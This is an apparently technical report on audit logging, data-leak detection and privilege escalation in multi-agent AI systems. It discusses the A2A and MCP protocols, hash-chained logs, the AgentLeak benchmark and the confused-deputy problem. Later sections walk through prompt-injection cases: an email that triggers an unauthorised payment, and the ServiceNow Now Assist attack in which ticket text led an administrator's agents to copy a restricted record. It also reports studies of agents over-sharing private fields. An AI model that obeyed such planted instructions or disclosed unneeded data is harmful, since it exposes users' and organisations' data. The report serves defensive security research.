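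The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to send each other tasks, reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). A2A's 2025 guidance for companies, which predates version 1.0, recommends that both sides pass on trace identifiers, log task identifiers and keep audit trails for access to sensitive data. An agent can follow the protocol without doing any of this. The guidance also explains that the body of an A2A message does not identify the user or the sending agent, because the identity travels separately in the web request's headers. A bank that archived only the message bodies could not tell from them which agent had sent each message.

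*A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional extension that lets an agent return a trace with its response, listing each tool and each other agent it called. If a called agent also supports the extension, the trace can include that agent's own trace. The bank could learn from this that the fraud-detection agent had passed the customer's details to a third company. But the fraud-detection company produces the trace, so the bank would have to trust that it is complete.

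The Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated its logging feature in the version released on 28 July 2026. The feature lets a tool server send diagnostic messages, such as "connection failed", to the agent's software. It was never suitable as an audit log, because the server sends messages only on request and Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) forbids them to contain credentials or personal identifying information. The feature will keep working for at least twelve months. The new version refers developers of new systems to OpenTelemetry or, for tools that run locally, to the program's standard error output.

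The same version standardizes the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers, so a trace can follow a tool call from the agent's application through the tool server to whatever the server calls next (Model Context Protocol release-candidate announcement, 2026). The underlying proposal specifies the format for passing on trace identifiers but does not require developers to pass them on.

The new version of MCP removes the session identifier, so a company that used it to group an agent's tool calls needs a trace or task identifier instead. The new version also puts the tool's name in the header of each web request, and servers reject requests whose header and body don't match. A gateway can therefore record which tool an agent called without reading the body.

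A single request may go from one agent to another through A2A and then to a tool through MCP. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) notes that developers complain about instrumenting each layer separately, and recommends recording A2A's task and context identifiers in every trace before a company has many agents. So the protocols can currently carry the identifiers that an audit log needs, but the company has to build the log itself.

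### Detecting changes to the log

An attacker who takes over an agent may try to edit the log to hide what the agent did, and so may an employee who made an embarrassing mistake. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function H, such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The log stores a fingerprint with each entry, which it computes from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

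h_i = H(h_(i−1) || entry_i)

The symbol || means joining two pieces of text end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each fingerprint depends on the previous one, so the third depends on all three entries. The fingerprints in the table below are made up and much shorter than real ones. Someone has removed the words "home address" from the second entry.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
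|---|---|---|
| 1. Support agent reads the profile of customer C-20718 | h_1 = 9c1e | 9c1e |
| 2. Support agent sends transaction history and home address | h_2 = 47b0 | d83a |
| 3. Fraud-detection agent returns a risk score | h_3 = e25f | 016c |

If the attacker changes only the text, an auditor who recomputes the fingerprints gets d83a where the log has 47b0, and knows that someone tampered with the log. A smarter attacker would also replace the second and third fingerprints to make the log look consistent. To catch this, the auditor needs a copy of the original final fingerprint, e25f, from somewhere the attacker could not reach. The bank might send the latest fingerprint to a separate system every minute. The chain protects only the entries up to the last fingerprint saved there.

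A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. In McKinsey's hospital example, a compromised scheduling agent falsely presents its request as coming from a physician. If the system logs that claim without checking it, the hash chain will preserve a false entry. The requester's name in the log should come from a system that authenticated the person.

The chain also can't show that the log is complete. If the support agent sends data through a connection that the logging software doesn't cover, no entry is created and the chain has no gap. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because only events that reach the log get numbers. A company can look for missing entries by comparing the log with an independent record, such as the network provider's list of connections or the fraud-detection company's invoice for the month's checks. If the invoice lists 10,400 checks but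 the log has 10,000 messages, some of the requests for checks went through a connection that wasn't logged.

### Writing the record first

Most software logs an action after carrying it out. If the program crashes in between, or an attacker stops it at that moment, the data has left and the log has no entry. For important actions, the gateway can instead write the record first:

1. The gateway writes an entry with the proposed message, its destination and the policy decision.
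2. It waits until the storage system confirms that it has saved the entry.
3. It sends the message.
4. It writes a second entry with the result.

If a crash leaves a first entry without a second, the investigator knows that the message may have gone out, but the bank would have to ask the recipient to find out whether it did. The gateway should write both entries, because a manipulated agent could skip a logging step that it controls.

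Recording each action before it happens requires two entries per action and adds a wait before each one. The wait is usually short compared with the seconds a model may take to choose its next step. Outages are a bigger problem because when the log is unavailable, the gateway must either hold the messages, which stops the agents' work, or send them without a record. Holding them also lets an attacker halt the bank's agents by overloading the log. A reasonable compromise is to require the record first for payments, deletions and messages that leave the company, and to log routine internal reads afterwards.

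### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and measured a log that combines several of these ideas. Their prototype, published in September 2026, intercepts an agent's tool calls and stores each as an event with eight parts:

- the action that the model proposed
- the guardrails that checked it, with their verdicts and the policy version
- any human approval
- the exact command that ran
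- its effects
- the sources and earlier results that the agent used
- the versions of the agent's code and tools
- for delegated work, the agent that asked, the matching event in that agent's log and the scope of the authority it passed on

Recording the proposal separately from the command lets an investigator detect a change between them, such as a guardrail removing a field. The last item lets an auditor follow a request from one agent's log to another's, even across companies.

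Events form a hash chain. The recorder also groups them into batches of, for example, 100, and combines their fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint M_t remains for batch t. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets the bank prove that one event belongs to a batch of 100 by supplying only seven other fingerprints. The recorder links each batch to the one before it:

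R_t = H(M_t || R_(t−1))

It then publishes the 32-byte value R_t on a public blockchain, which receives no event content. Anyone can later check an event against R_t without trusting the company that kept the log.

The researchers measured five versions of the system, each adding one layer to the previous version. The table gives results for 10,000 synthetic events.

| Version | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
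|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| Batches | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| Blockchain | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% |

In a fork, the company keeps two versions of the log and shows each to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so only a published fingerprint can expose the deception.

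The researchers tampered with the log at ten positions, and the hash chain missed only the change to the last event, so the 90% detection rate does not apply equally to every entry. Each event stores the fingerprint of the one before it, so the newest event has no later one to protect it. Batching closed this gap in the test, but in a running system the newest events would remain unprotected until the recorder sealed their batch and published the result.

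The full system takes about 48 microseconds per event, according to the paper's table. Plain logging already takes 20, so the increase is about 27, although the paper describes all 48 as added time. Either number is tiny compared with the time a tool call takes. The slowest events take 30 milliseconds because the recorder signs a transaction once per batch, which the researchers say a production system could do in the background. Using assumed prices, they estimate the blockchain fees at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

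The structured fields helped more with investigations than the cryptography did. The researchers planted a prompt injection in a synthetic log and looked for the guardrail check on the harmful action. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search on the policy field returned only the correct event. A text search for whether an agent had delegated the action returned 13 matches, again with only one correct. A company could get this benefit without a hash chain or a blockchain. But the comparison favors the system, because the researchers wrote the queries themselves and compared it with a basic text search rather than a mature audit product.

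Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real sessions of a coding agent, but these contained only 38 events and no delegation, so the fields for exchanges between agents remain untested on real data. The perfect detection rates apply only to events that reached the recorder. They say that the system does not guarantee a complete record, and that new entries may be false after an attacker takes over the machine.

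The researchers think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for a company's internal audits. Publishing fingerprints on a blockchain makes sense mainly when two organisations may have a dispute and haven't agreed in advance on someone to keep the record. The bank and its fraud-detection supplier could instead name a record-keeper in their contract.

### Keeping a log without copying everyone's data

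The bank could store the whole message to prove that an agent leaked a home address, but then the log would also contain the address. Over time, a full log collects sensitive data from every system the agents use, and usually more people can search the log than could open the original records. An attacker might prefer the log to the customer database. The bank can reduce this risk in four main ways.

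Redaction replaces sensitive text before the log stores it, so "12 Elm Street" becomes "[home address]". The log still shows that the message contained an address, which is the most important fact in the bank example. But software has to recognise the address first, and whatever it misses goes into the log. Redaction is also permanent, so if the customer later asks exactly which details the bank disclosed, the bank can't use the log to find out.

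A log can store a hash of each message, a kind of fingerprint, instead of its text. An investigator who obtains a copy of the message elsewhere can confirm that it matches the hash, but can't read the message from the hash alone. An attacker can still recover short or predictable data by guessing. For example, there are only a billion possible nine-digit customer numbers, so an attacker can hash each one and look for a match. Using a secret key in the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

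A reference in the log identifies the original data, for instance "customer record C-20718, version 12, fields 1 to 6". This creates no second copy, and existing access rules continue to protect the data. OpenAI recommends that companies preserve references and details of decisions while minimising private content. But if the bank overwrites old versions of customer records, the log can no longer show what the agent sent. References also work badly for text that the agent wrote itself, because it may not be stored anywhere else.

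The bank can also keep the full messages in a separate encrypted store with few authorised readers and a short retention period. This gives investigators the best evidence but exposes the most data if someone breaches the store. If the bank uses an AI agent to review the logs, that agent can also read all the data in them, and OpenAI warns that the review itself can cause a leak.

Agent Flight Recorder keeps hashes and basic details, such as the tool's name, in a permanent log and stores the encrypted content separately. Each event has its own key, so a company can let an auditor read only three events out of a thousand. If a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient can read every event in it.

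Separate storage also helps when a company has to erase personal data. Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, but the company can delete the content and leave its fingerprint in place. In Agent Flight Recorder, deleting only an event's key isn't enough, because the company can recompute it from the batch key. In the published design, it can also recompute the batch key from a master secret, so erasure requires more than deleting either key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their method satisfies EU data protection law.

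For most internal exchanges, the bank would only need to log references and data categories. Keeping an encrypted full copy of messages to outside companies for a limited time is justified, because the bank can't inspect the recipient's systems and may have to tell customers exactly what it disclosed.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of regulated products such as lifts. An agent is not high-risk merely because it exchanges data with other agents.

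Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. The article sets out minimum contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems it does not list fields such as a parent task or data categories, and, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, it does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering.

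Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their work, to keep the system's automatically generated logs when those logs are under their control. They must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. If an agent runs on a provider's platform, the provider may control some of the logs, and Article 19 gives providers a similar duty for the logs they control. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial regulation already requires.

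The EU has postponed these duties through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, these articles might not apply to McKinsey's bank. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and it does not list answering customers' questions about payments. But the General Data Protection Regulation already applies to the exchange. It requires the bank to limit personal data to what is needed for the purpose and to be able to show that it does so, which is difficult without some record of what its agents send.

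## Detecting data leaks between agents

A log may show that the bank's support agent sent a customer's home address to the fraud-detection agent, but a person or a program still has to notice it. A program needs an exact definition of a leak. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) provides one, along with a benchmark that measures how often agents leak data and how well software detects the leaks.

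### What counts as a leak

A leak occurs when a protected field appears somewhere the task does not require it. By this definition, the home address in the bank's message is a leak even if the support agent had permission to read it and the bank had approved the recipient.

In AgentLeak's notation, a leak has occurred if there is a field v_i in V \ A and a channel C_j for which

sim(v_i, content(C_j)) > τ

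V is the private vault, the set of sensitive fields to protect. A is the allowed set, the few fields the task needs, and V \ A is the rest of the vault. A channel is any place where data can appear, such as the final output, an inter-agent message, shared memory or the arguments of a tool call. The function sim scores how closely a channel's content matches a field in meaning, and the researchers set the threshold τ at 0.72. Because the score depends on meaning, a sentence about treating a patient for diabetes can count as disclosing the diagnosis code.

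Choosing the allowed set takes most of the judgement. For each domain, two specialists, such as a compliance officer or a lawyer, rated how necessary each field was for the task. A field entered the allowed set only if both rated it as at least probably required. The median vault has 29 fields, of which three are allowed, so an agent that forwards the whole record will almost always leak. A company applying this definition would have to decide which fields are allowed for each of its own tasks.

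### AgentLeak's results

The benchmark has 1,000 invented scenarios, split equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Half are ordinary tasks and half include an attack, such as a prompt injection. The researchers ran each scenario on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral Large. Each model did the task once as a single agent and once as a pair, with a coordinator that delegated to a worker. After the researchers dropped 21 failed runs, 4,979 traces remained, each covering both versions of the task.

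| Where the leak appeared | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Inter-agent messages | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of these places, two agents | 68.9% |

Splitting the work between two agents reduced data leaks in the final output but increased total exposure, because the agents shared so much data with each other. The researchers acknowledge that the coordinator's more structured instructions may partly explain the reduction in output leaks.

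Checking only final outputs missed about 60% of the traces that leaked (41.7 / 68.9). Of 4,979 traces, 68.9% leaked somewhere, and 41.7% (2,076) leaked in messages or memory but had a clean output. The paper's summary gives 41.7% as the share of violations missed, but it is the share of all traces, including those that didn't leak.

Checking only final outputs would have missed the largest share of leaks in the model with the cleanest outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of final outputs and 28.1% of messages, so an output check would have missed 88% of its leaking traces. Mistral Large leaked in 47.5% of final outputs and 96.2% of messages, so the check would have missed about half. A company that tests models only by reading their final outputs may therefore be most misled about the model that looks safest.

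Checking messages alone would have identified nearly every leaking trace. Every trace with a leak in memory also had one in a message or in the output. This may not hold in systems where agents communicate mainly through stored notes.

Messages between agents may leak more data because agents tend to pass on the full context of a task. Models may also be less careful when they write to software. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave four models requests for sensitive data and changed only the description of the recipient. Leakage rose from 83.3% for a human user to 94.8% for an AI agent. The difference almost disappeared when the models had to answer in JSON, a structured data format (82.6% against 83.1%). In a follow-up with GPT-4o, describing the recipient as a human engineer also increased the number of fields leaked, so the technical setting may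 matter more than whether the recipient is an agent. A similar follow-up with Llama 3.3 70B did not confirm the effect.

### Markers, patterns and a judge

AgentLeak combines three detectors. The simplest searches for markers, which are unique strings that the researchers planted in the vault. A bank could do the same by creating a fake customer with an account number that exists nowhere else. If the number appears in a message, a person or program has copied that record. Markers produce no false alarms, but they can't detect leaks of records that lack them, and an agent can leak a record's meaning without copying the marker.

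A second detector searches for known formats, such as the digit groups of a US social security number, a card number with a valid check digit or a standard diagnosis code. It can mistake a ticket number like "TIC-987-65-4321" for a social security number, and it can't detect paraphrased information.

The third is a language-model judge, which checks whether the text conveys a protected field, however it is worded. The researchers used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model that is cheap to run on many messages.

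The detectors were tested on 1,000 pieces of text from the traces. Recall is the share of leaks a detector finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean texts it flags as leaks.

| Detectors | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | 8% | 0% |
| Markers and patterns | 18% | 0.2% |
| Judge alone | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The paper reports the judge's false-positive rate as 4.8% in the text but 6.2% in the table, where 4.8% is the rate for all three detectors together. If the system raises an alert whenever any detector does, adding markers and patterns to the judge cannot reduce false alarms, so the true rate for the whole system may be above 4.8%. In a separate check, an expert reviewed 100 detected leaks and confirmed 94.

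The judge's threshold also needs resetting for each new system. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) reused 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios with a different judge, Mistral-Small-24B. Human reviewers labeled 299 texts that exact matching could not settle and found 32 leaks. Lowering the threshold from AgentLeak's 0.72 to 0.50 reduced the number of leaks the new judge missed from six to two, without adding false alarms.

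### How many alerts are real

Even a false-positive rate of 4.8% can make most alerts false when leaks are rare. Suppose a company's agents send 100,000 messages and 1% of them leak data. The detectors find 93.4% of the 1,000 leaks, which gives 934 true alerts. They also flag 4.8% of the 99,000 clean messages, which gives 4,752 false alerts. Only about 16% of the 5,686 alerts are real. At two minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about 190 hours to check them all.

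If b is the share of messages that leak, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

share of alerts that are real = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

The paper reports that 95.2% of the combined system's alerts were correct, which matches this formula if about half of the test texts were leaks. A balanced test set is reasonable for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show what share of the alerts a reviewer sees will be correct. The 1% leak rate in the example is an assumption, and a company can estimate its own rate by having people label a random sample of messages.

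The next table applies AgentLeak's published error rates to the same 100,000 messages. The last row uses the paper's figures for a stricter threshold of 0.85.

| Detectors | Leaks found, out of 1,000 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Markers and patterns | 180 | 198 | 48% |
| All three | 934 | 4,752 | 16% |
| Judge with threshold 0.85 | 787 | 1,188 | 40% |

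Raising the threshold removes three-quarters of the false alerts but lets 147 more leaks go undetected. That is worthwhile if people have to review every alert. The lower threshold is better if there are enough reviewers or an inexpensive second automated check. A bank might accept many more false alerts for messages that leave the company than for internal ones, because a single external leak may require it to notify a customer.

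### Doubts about the benchmark

Inter-agent messages leaked data in 69.3% of the runs without an attack and 66.3% of those with a strong one, so the attacks in half of the scenarios do not explain the high leak rate. The agents shared too much during ordinary work.

In a smaller test of four real agent frameworks, El Yagoubi and colleagues found leaks in only 28% to 35% of messages, well below the headline figure of two-thirds. They attribute the gap to the attacks in the main data, but the leak rate there is the same with and without attacks. Something else must explain the gap, perhaps the choice of scenarios or the way the researchers connected the agents. Two-thirds is therefore a poor estimate of the leak rate in any given company's system.

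The benchmark counts unneeded sharing between trusted agents as a leak, even when it may cause no harm. If a hospital runs both agents on its own servers and nobody else reads the messages, for example, the patient may be unaffected. The researchers describe their results as violations of data minimisation, the principle of sharing only the data that a task requires, and do not claim that each one is a breach. Excess sharing still makes a later attack more damaging, because anyone who compromises the receiving agent or its logs gets the extra data too. A company should report these cases separately from disclosures to people or organisations with no right to the data.

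*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) separately labels whether a task needs each fact and which employees may see it, across 265 workplace scenarios. For example, HR may know about a colleague's medical appointment, but an employee arranging a meeting needs to know only that the colleague is busy. Even state-of-the-art models failed to reliably filter out unneeded facts or to keep information from people who shouldn't have it. So the problem remains when the standard accounts for who receives the data. Giving each agent only its own user's data reduced violations substantially, but largely because the agents shared less of everything, including what the task needed.

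### Newer models and larger systems

AgentLeak's five models date from 2024, and its agents worked only in pairs. The closest thing to a replication is Ogundoyin and Ikram's study, which arranged two to ten agents in several ways, including a hierarchy and a network where every agent could message every other. With the model Qwen3-32B, in every arrangement, 60.6% to 62.8% of scenarios had an unauthorised disclosure somewhere.

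The arrangement of agents made more difference to where the data went. Protected data reached one of the added agents in 34% to 52% of scenarios in the larger systems, compared with zero by definition in the original pair. The study treats every added agent as unauthorised, although a real company would usually add an agent because that agent needs some of the data.

The researchers then repeated the test with other models. Across the larger systems, data reached an added agent in 57% to 66% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, 21% to 24% with Llama 3.3 70B and 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The software that connects the agents mattered even more. With the same model and scenarios, leakage ranged from 0.29% with Google's Agent Development Kit to 43.4% with Microsoft's AutoGen, so a company can't assume that a leak rate reported for its model applies to its own system. A low rate doesn't always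 mean that a system withheld the real values, because some systems passed on incorrect ones instead.

The newest models still leak when they send data to outsiders. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 936 office tasks involving email, calendars and other applications. In one example, GPT-6 Astra included a sensitive background-check record when updating a hiring manager about a candidate. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4%. These rates aren't comparable with AgentLeak's, because *AgentCIScope* measured disclosures to outside recipients and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked.

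In that study, repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a single clean test run is weak evidence that an agent doesn't leak data. Agents leaked personal preferences in 84.7% of cases but credit card details in only 17.1%. Pattern detectors are good at finding card numbers, which these agents mostly protected already, but bad at finding preferences.

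Better models alone may not solve the problem. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of open-weight models talk to each other about everyday tasks. The models that shared more of the necessary information also shared more of the private information. Leakage rose up to threefold when the conversation went from one turn to six. *AgentSocialBench* (2026) likewise reports that more capable models did the tasks better but leaked more. Leakage in that benchmark was highest among agents that worked for the same user in different areas of life, at roughly double the rate of agents dealing with other people. Agents with the same owner may therefore need closer checking than one might expect.

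### Filtering fields before sending them

A detector that reads the log finds a leak only after it has happened, whereas a filter checks each message before delivery and removes or replaces what the recipient shouldn't get. A filter can stop leaks only in the channels it checks. In AgentLeak's tests of defences, a filter on final outputs reduced leaks there from 48% to 1% but left leaks in messages and memory at 31%. A privacy instruction in the prompt cut output leaks to 19% but internal leaks only to 29%.

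The researchers then built a filter that checked messages and memory as well. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The result is encouraging, but the filter used the benchmark's own list of allowed fields, which gave it the correct answers in advance. In another 50 scenarios, the researchers banned agents from sharing any sensitive data, and task completion dropped to between 35% and 65% because agents need some of that data to do their work. A filter therefore has to distinguish the sensitive data they need from the rest.

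Ogundoyin and Ikram tested RECONS, a filter that must find the protected values itself. It then checks whether the recipient may have each value, and replaces or rewrites any that the recipient may not have. They compared RECONS with removing every detected value and with Presidio, an open-source tool that recognises common types of personal data.

| Filter | Forbidden values still exposed | Permitted values delivered |
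|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Remove every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

With no filter, 96.7% of the forbidden values were exposed. RECONS stopped about as many leaks as removing everything, and it let far more legitimate data through. But the delivery rates for legitimate data are based on only 303 permitted values, and the difference between RECONS and removing everything comes from ten of the 405 scenarios. The paper also reports that 0% of permitted values arrived with no filter, which is inconsistent with the paper's own definition. A simpler version, which used a fixed list of permitted fields and ignored the recipient, delivered all the permitted values and exposed 29.8% of the forbidden ones. In this test, using a list of permitted fields mattered much more than checking who would receive them.

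RECONS never detected 95.5% of the values that it failed to stop. It missed most often when the text was sensitive because of its meaning, such as an internal assessment or a legal strategy, and 55.7% of such values got through. A filter that has to recognise sensitive text therefore misses the same kinds of text as a detector that reads the log afterwards. False alarms also do more harm in a filter. In the earlier example, a false alert wastes two minutes of a reviewer's time, but a filter with the same error rate would alter 4,752 clean messages, some of which would then lack information that the receiving agent needed.

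Messages with named fields avoid much of this difficulty. If the support agent has to fill in a form with fields for a payment's amount, merchant and time, the filter can compare the field names with the allowed set instead of having to recognise an address in a paragraph. Tool calls already use named fields. RECONS's detector initially found only 39% of formatted values, such as account numbers, in tool-call arguments, compared with 85% in inter-agent messages, so checking field names would help most in tool calls. An agent could still put the address in a field meant for something else, and any free-text field would still need a detector.

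The filter can also reduce the detail in a field. *ToolMinimize* (2026) proposes rewriting the arguments of a tool call to the minimum that the tool needs. An agent asking for a weather forecast might give the location as "Memorial Sloan Kettering", a cancer hospital, when "New York, NY" would be enough. Blocking the call would deprive the user of a forecast, and allowing it unchanged could reveal that the user is a patient. *MNC* (2026) applies a similar idea to scheduling, where the coordinating agent needs to know when everyone is free but not why people are busy. In its design, the application decides what an agent may disclose, since a receiving agent that set the rules could ask for more than it needs.

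Agents can't be relied on to pass these restrictions along in ordinary prose. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied summaries that one agent writes for the next in *Facts Without Rules*. When the summary had to fit in 25 words, the facts almost always survived, but restrictions such as "for the scheduler only" often disappeared or became weaker. When a restriction survived but was vague, such as "use discretion", the next agent leaked in 38% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, compared with less than 15% for an explicit rule.

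The researchers then attached a machine-readable list of who was allowed to receive each item. Leaks fell to 0 of 48 cases on both main models. When they deliberately put errors in the list, leaks returned in 44 of 48 cases. The format helps only if the list is accurate, so someone at the company has to update it as tasks change.

Prompts can still reduce leaks in what an agent writes for outsiders. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested an instruction that told the agent, before writing, to name the recipient and what that recipient should receive. Leakage fell for every model, and the share of useful results rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. An instruction is easy to add, but the model may not follow it, and AgentLeak's privacy prompt barely changed what agents sent each other.

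A sensible design for the bank would restrict the fraud-check message to a few named fields and run the judge only on free text. The bank could test this design by planting markers in fake customer records and asking the support agent about those customers' payments. If a marker from the home address field appears in the gateway's outgoing messages, the bank has found a leak without exposing a real customer's data, and it knows which field the filter missed.

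## How one agent gains privileges through another

In McKinsey's hospital example, the compromised scheduling agent gets patient records through another agent's access. Programmers met this problem decades before AI agents existed.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

This problem is usually called the confused deputy, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing file. One user named that file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there,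 the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission from Tymshare, and it could not specify which one it was using for which file. Hardy rejects the idea of having the compiler check the file name, because users sometimes had good reasons to send output to another directory and somebody would have had to update the check whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare then let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but other programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. Under that system, the user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file and would not have had one.

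A confused deputy is a program that uses its privileges for a party that lacks them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives three reasons why agents make the problem harder. A model's decisions depend on its prompt and can vary between runs. Authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services instead of staying within one operating system. And the harmful request can arrive inside an email or document, whereas in the classic example a compiler received a file name as an explicit parameter.

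In the paper's example, a user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without including the user's read-only limit. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can authenticate the finance agent but cannot detect that the request originated in an email. It should have refused the payment, but it could have done so only if the request had included the read-only limit.

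### Four routes to the hospital's records

Several other attacks have the same result as a confused deputy but need different defences. The table applies each to the hospital.

| Route | What happens | What the hospital should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | The scheduling agent asks for a patient's record, and the clinical-data agent fetches it using its own access | The scheduling agent's request |
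| Combined permissions | The clinical-data agent, which can't email outsiders, passes a record to the reminder agent, which can | The email containing the record |
| Forged identity | An attacker's program logs in to the records system as the clinical-data agent | The login |
| Inherited rights | A physician starts the scheduling agent, which runs with the physician's access and opens a record while moving an appointment | Opening a record for that task |

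McKinsey's scenario is a confused deputy problem that also involves a false claim. The scheduling agent says that a physician made the request. If the clinical-data agent accepts that statement in place of a credential, it uses its own access for a party that has none. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a simpler case with one agent. An employee who can't open the human resources database asks an agent to show everyone's salary, and the agent does so because it has access to the database for administrative work. The paper proposes that the agent act with the employee's permissions instead of its own. Under that rule, the hospital's records system would check what the scheduling agent may read and refuse the request.

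That remedy doesn't stop agents from combining their permissions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) takes the distinction from research on Android phones. Suppose one app can read a user's Gmail credentials but has no internet access. If it passes them to an app with internet access, the two can send out something that neither could send alone. The hospital's clinical-data agent is allowed to read records, and the reminder agent is allowed to write to patients, so a check on either agent's permissions finds nothing wrong. To stop the email, the hospital has to know where the email's contents came from.

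A forged identity differs from a confused deputy because the system correctly applies the clinical-data agent's permissions, but to the wrong program. McKinsey lists this as a separate risk, as do the six national cyber security agencies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also distinguishes stolen credentials from the confused deputy. Stronger authentication would help against a forged login but not in McKinsey's scenario, where the scheduling agent can prove its identity and still has no right to the records.

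Inherited rights are harder to spot in advance because the agent's access depends on who starts it. A scheduling agent that is nearly harmless when a receptionist uses it can open medical records when a physician does, without going through a second agent. This is dangerous because the agent also reads text from other people, such as the notes that patients attach to appointments.

If agents share an execution environment, an attacker may be able to take over another agent without sending it a request. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reports on flaws that the security company Varonis found in Google's platform for building chatbots. Custom code for every agent in a project ran in one environment, which had excessive privileges and files that the code could overwrite. Someone with basic permissions could therefore use one agent to take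 control of the others. Google patched the flaws between April and June 2026. The defence against this kind of attack is to isolate agents from each other. A permission check between agents would not have stopped it, because the attacker changes the other agent directly.

Researchers define "confused deputy" differently. Ji and colleagues apply the term to any attack in which one agent sends another direct instructions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* applies it only when the user who started the task lacks permission. Under that narrower definition, the attack on ServiceNow described below would not count, because an administrator with every necessary permission had started the task. But the administrator had not written the instructions the agents followed.

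### ServiceNow's helpful agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist platform adds AI agents to that software. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed that a user with very few rights could obtain restricted data through an administrator's agents.

Now Assist agents can call each other even if no developer has put them in the same workflow. When an agent can't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator searches for another that can help. By default, the conditions for this are met: the language model supports the search, and the agents are on the same team and "discoverable". Agents deployed to the same chat channel join the same team automatically, often without anyone at the company realising it. The agents run with the rights of the user who started the conversation,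 unless the company configures them otherwise.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorises incident tickets, and the other reads, creates and updates records. Costello then created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and this user put instructions for an agent in a ticket's description. When the administrator set the categorising agent to work on the ticket, it followed the instructions and recruited the record agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the low-privileged user's own ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

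Access control worked as designed at each step:

| Action | Whose rights applied | Did those rights allow it? | Did the task need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the ticket | The low-privileged user's | Yes | Not part of the task |
| Reading that ticket | The administrator's | Yes | Yes |
| Reading the restricted ticket | The administrator's | Yes | No |
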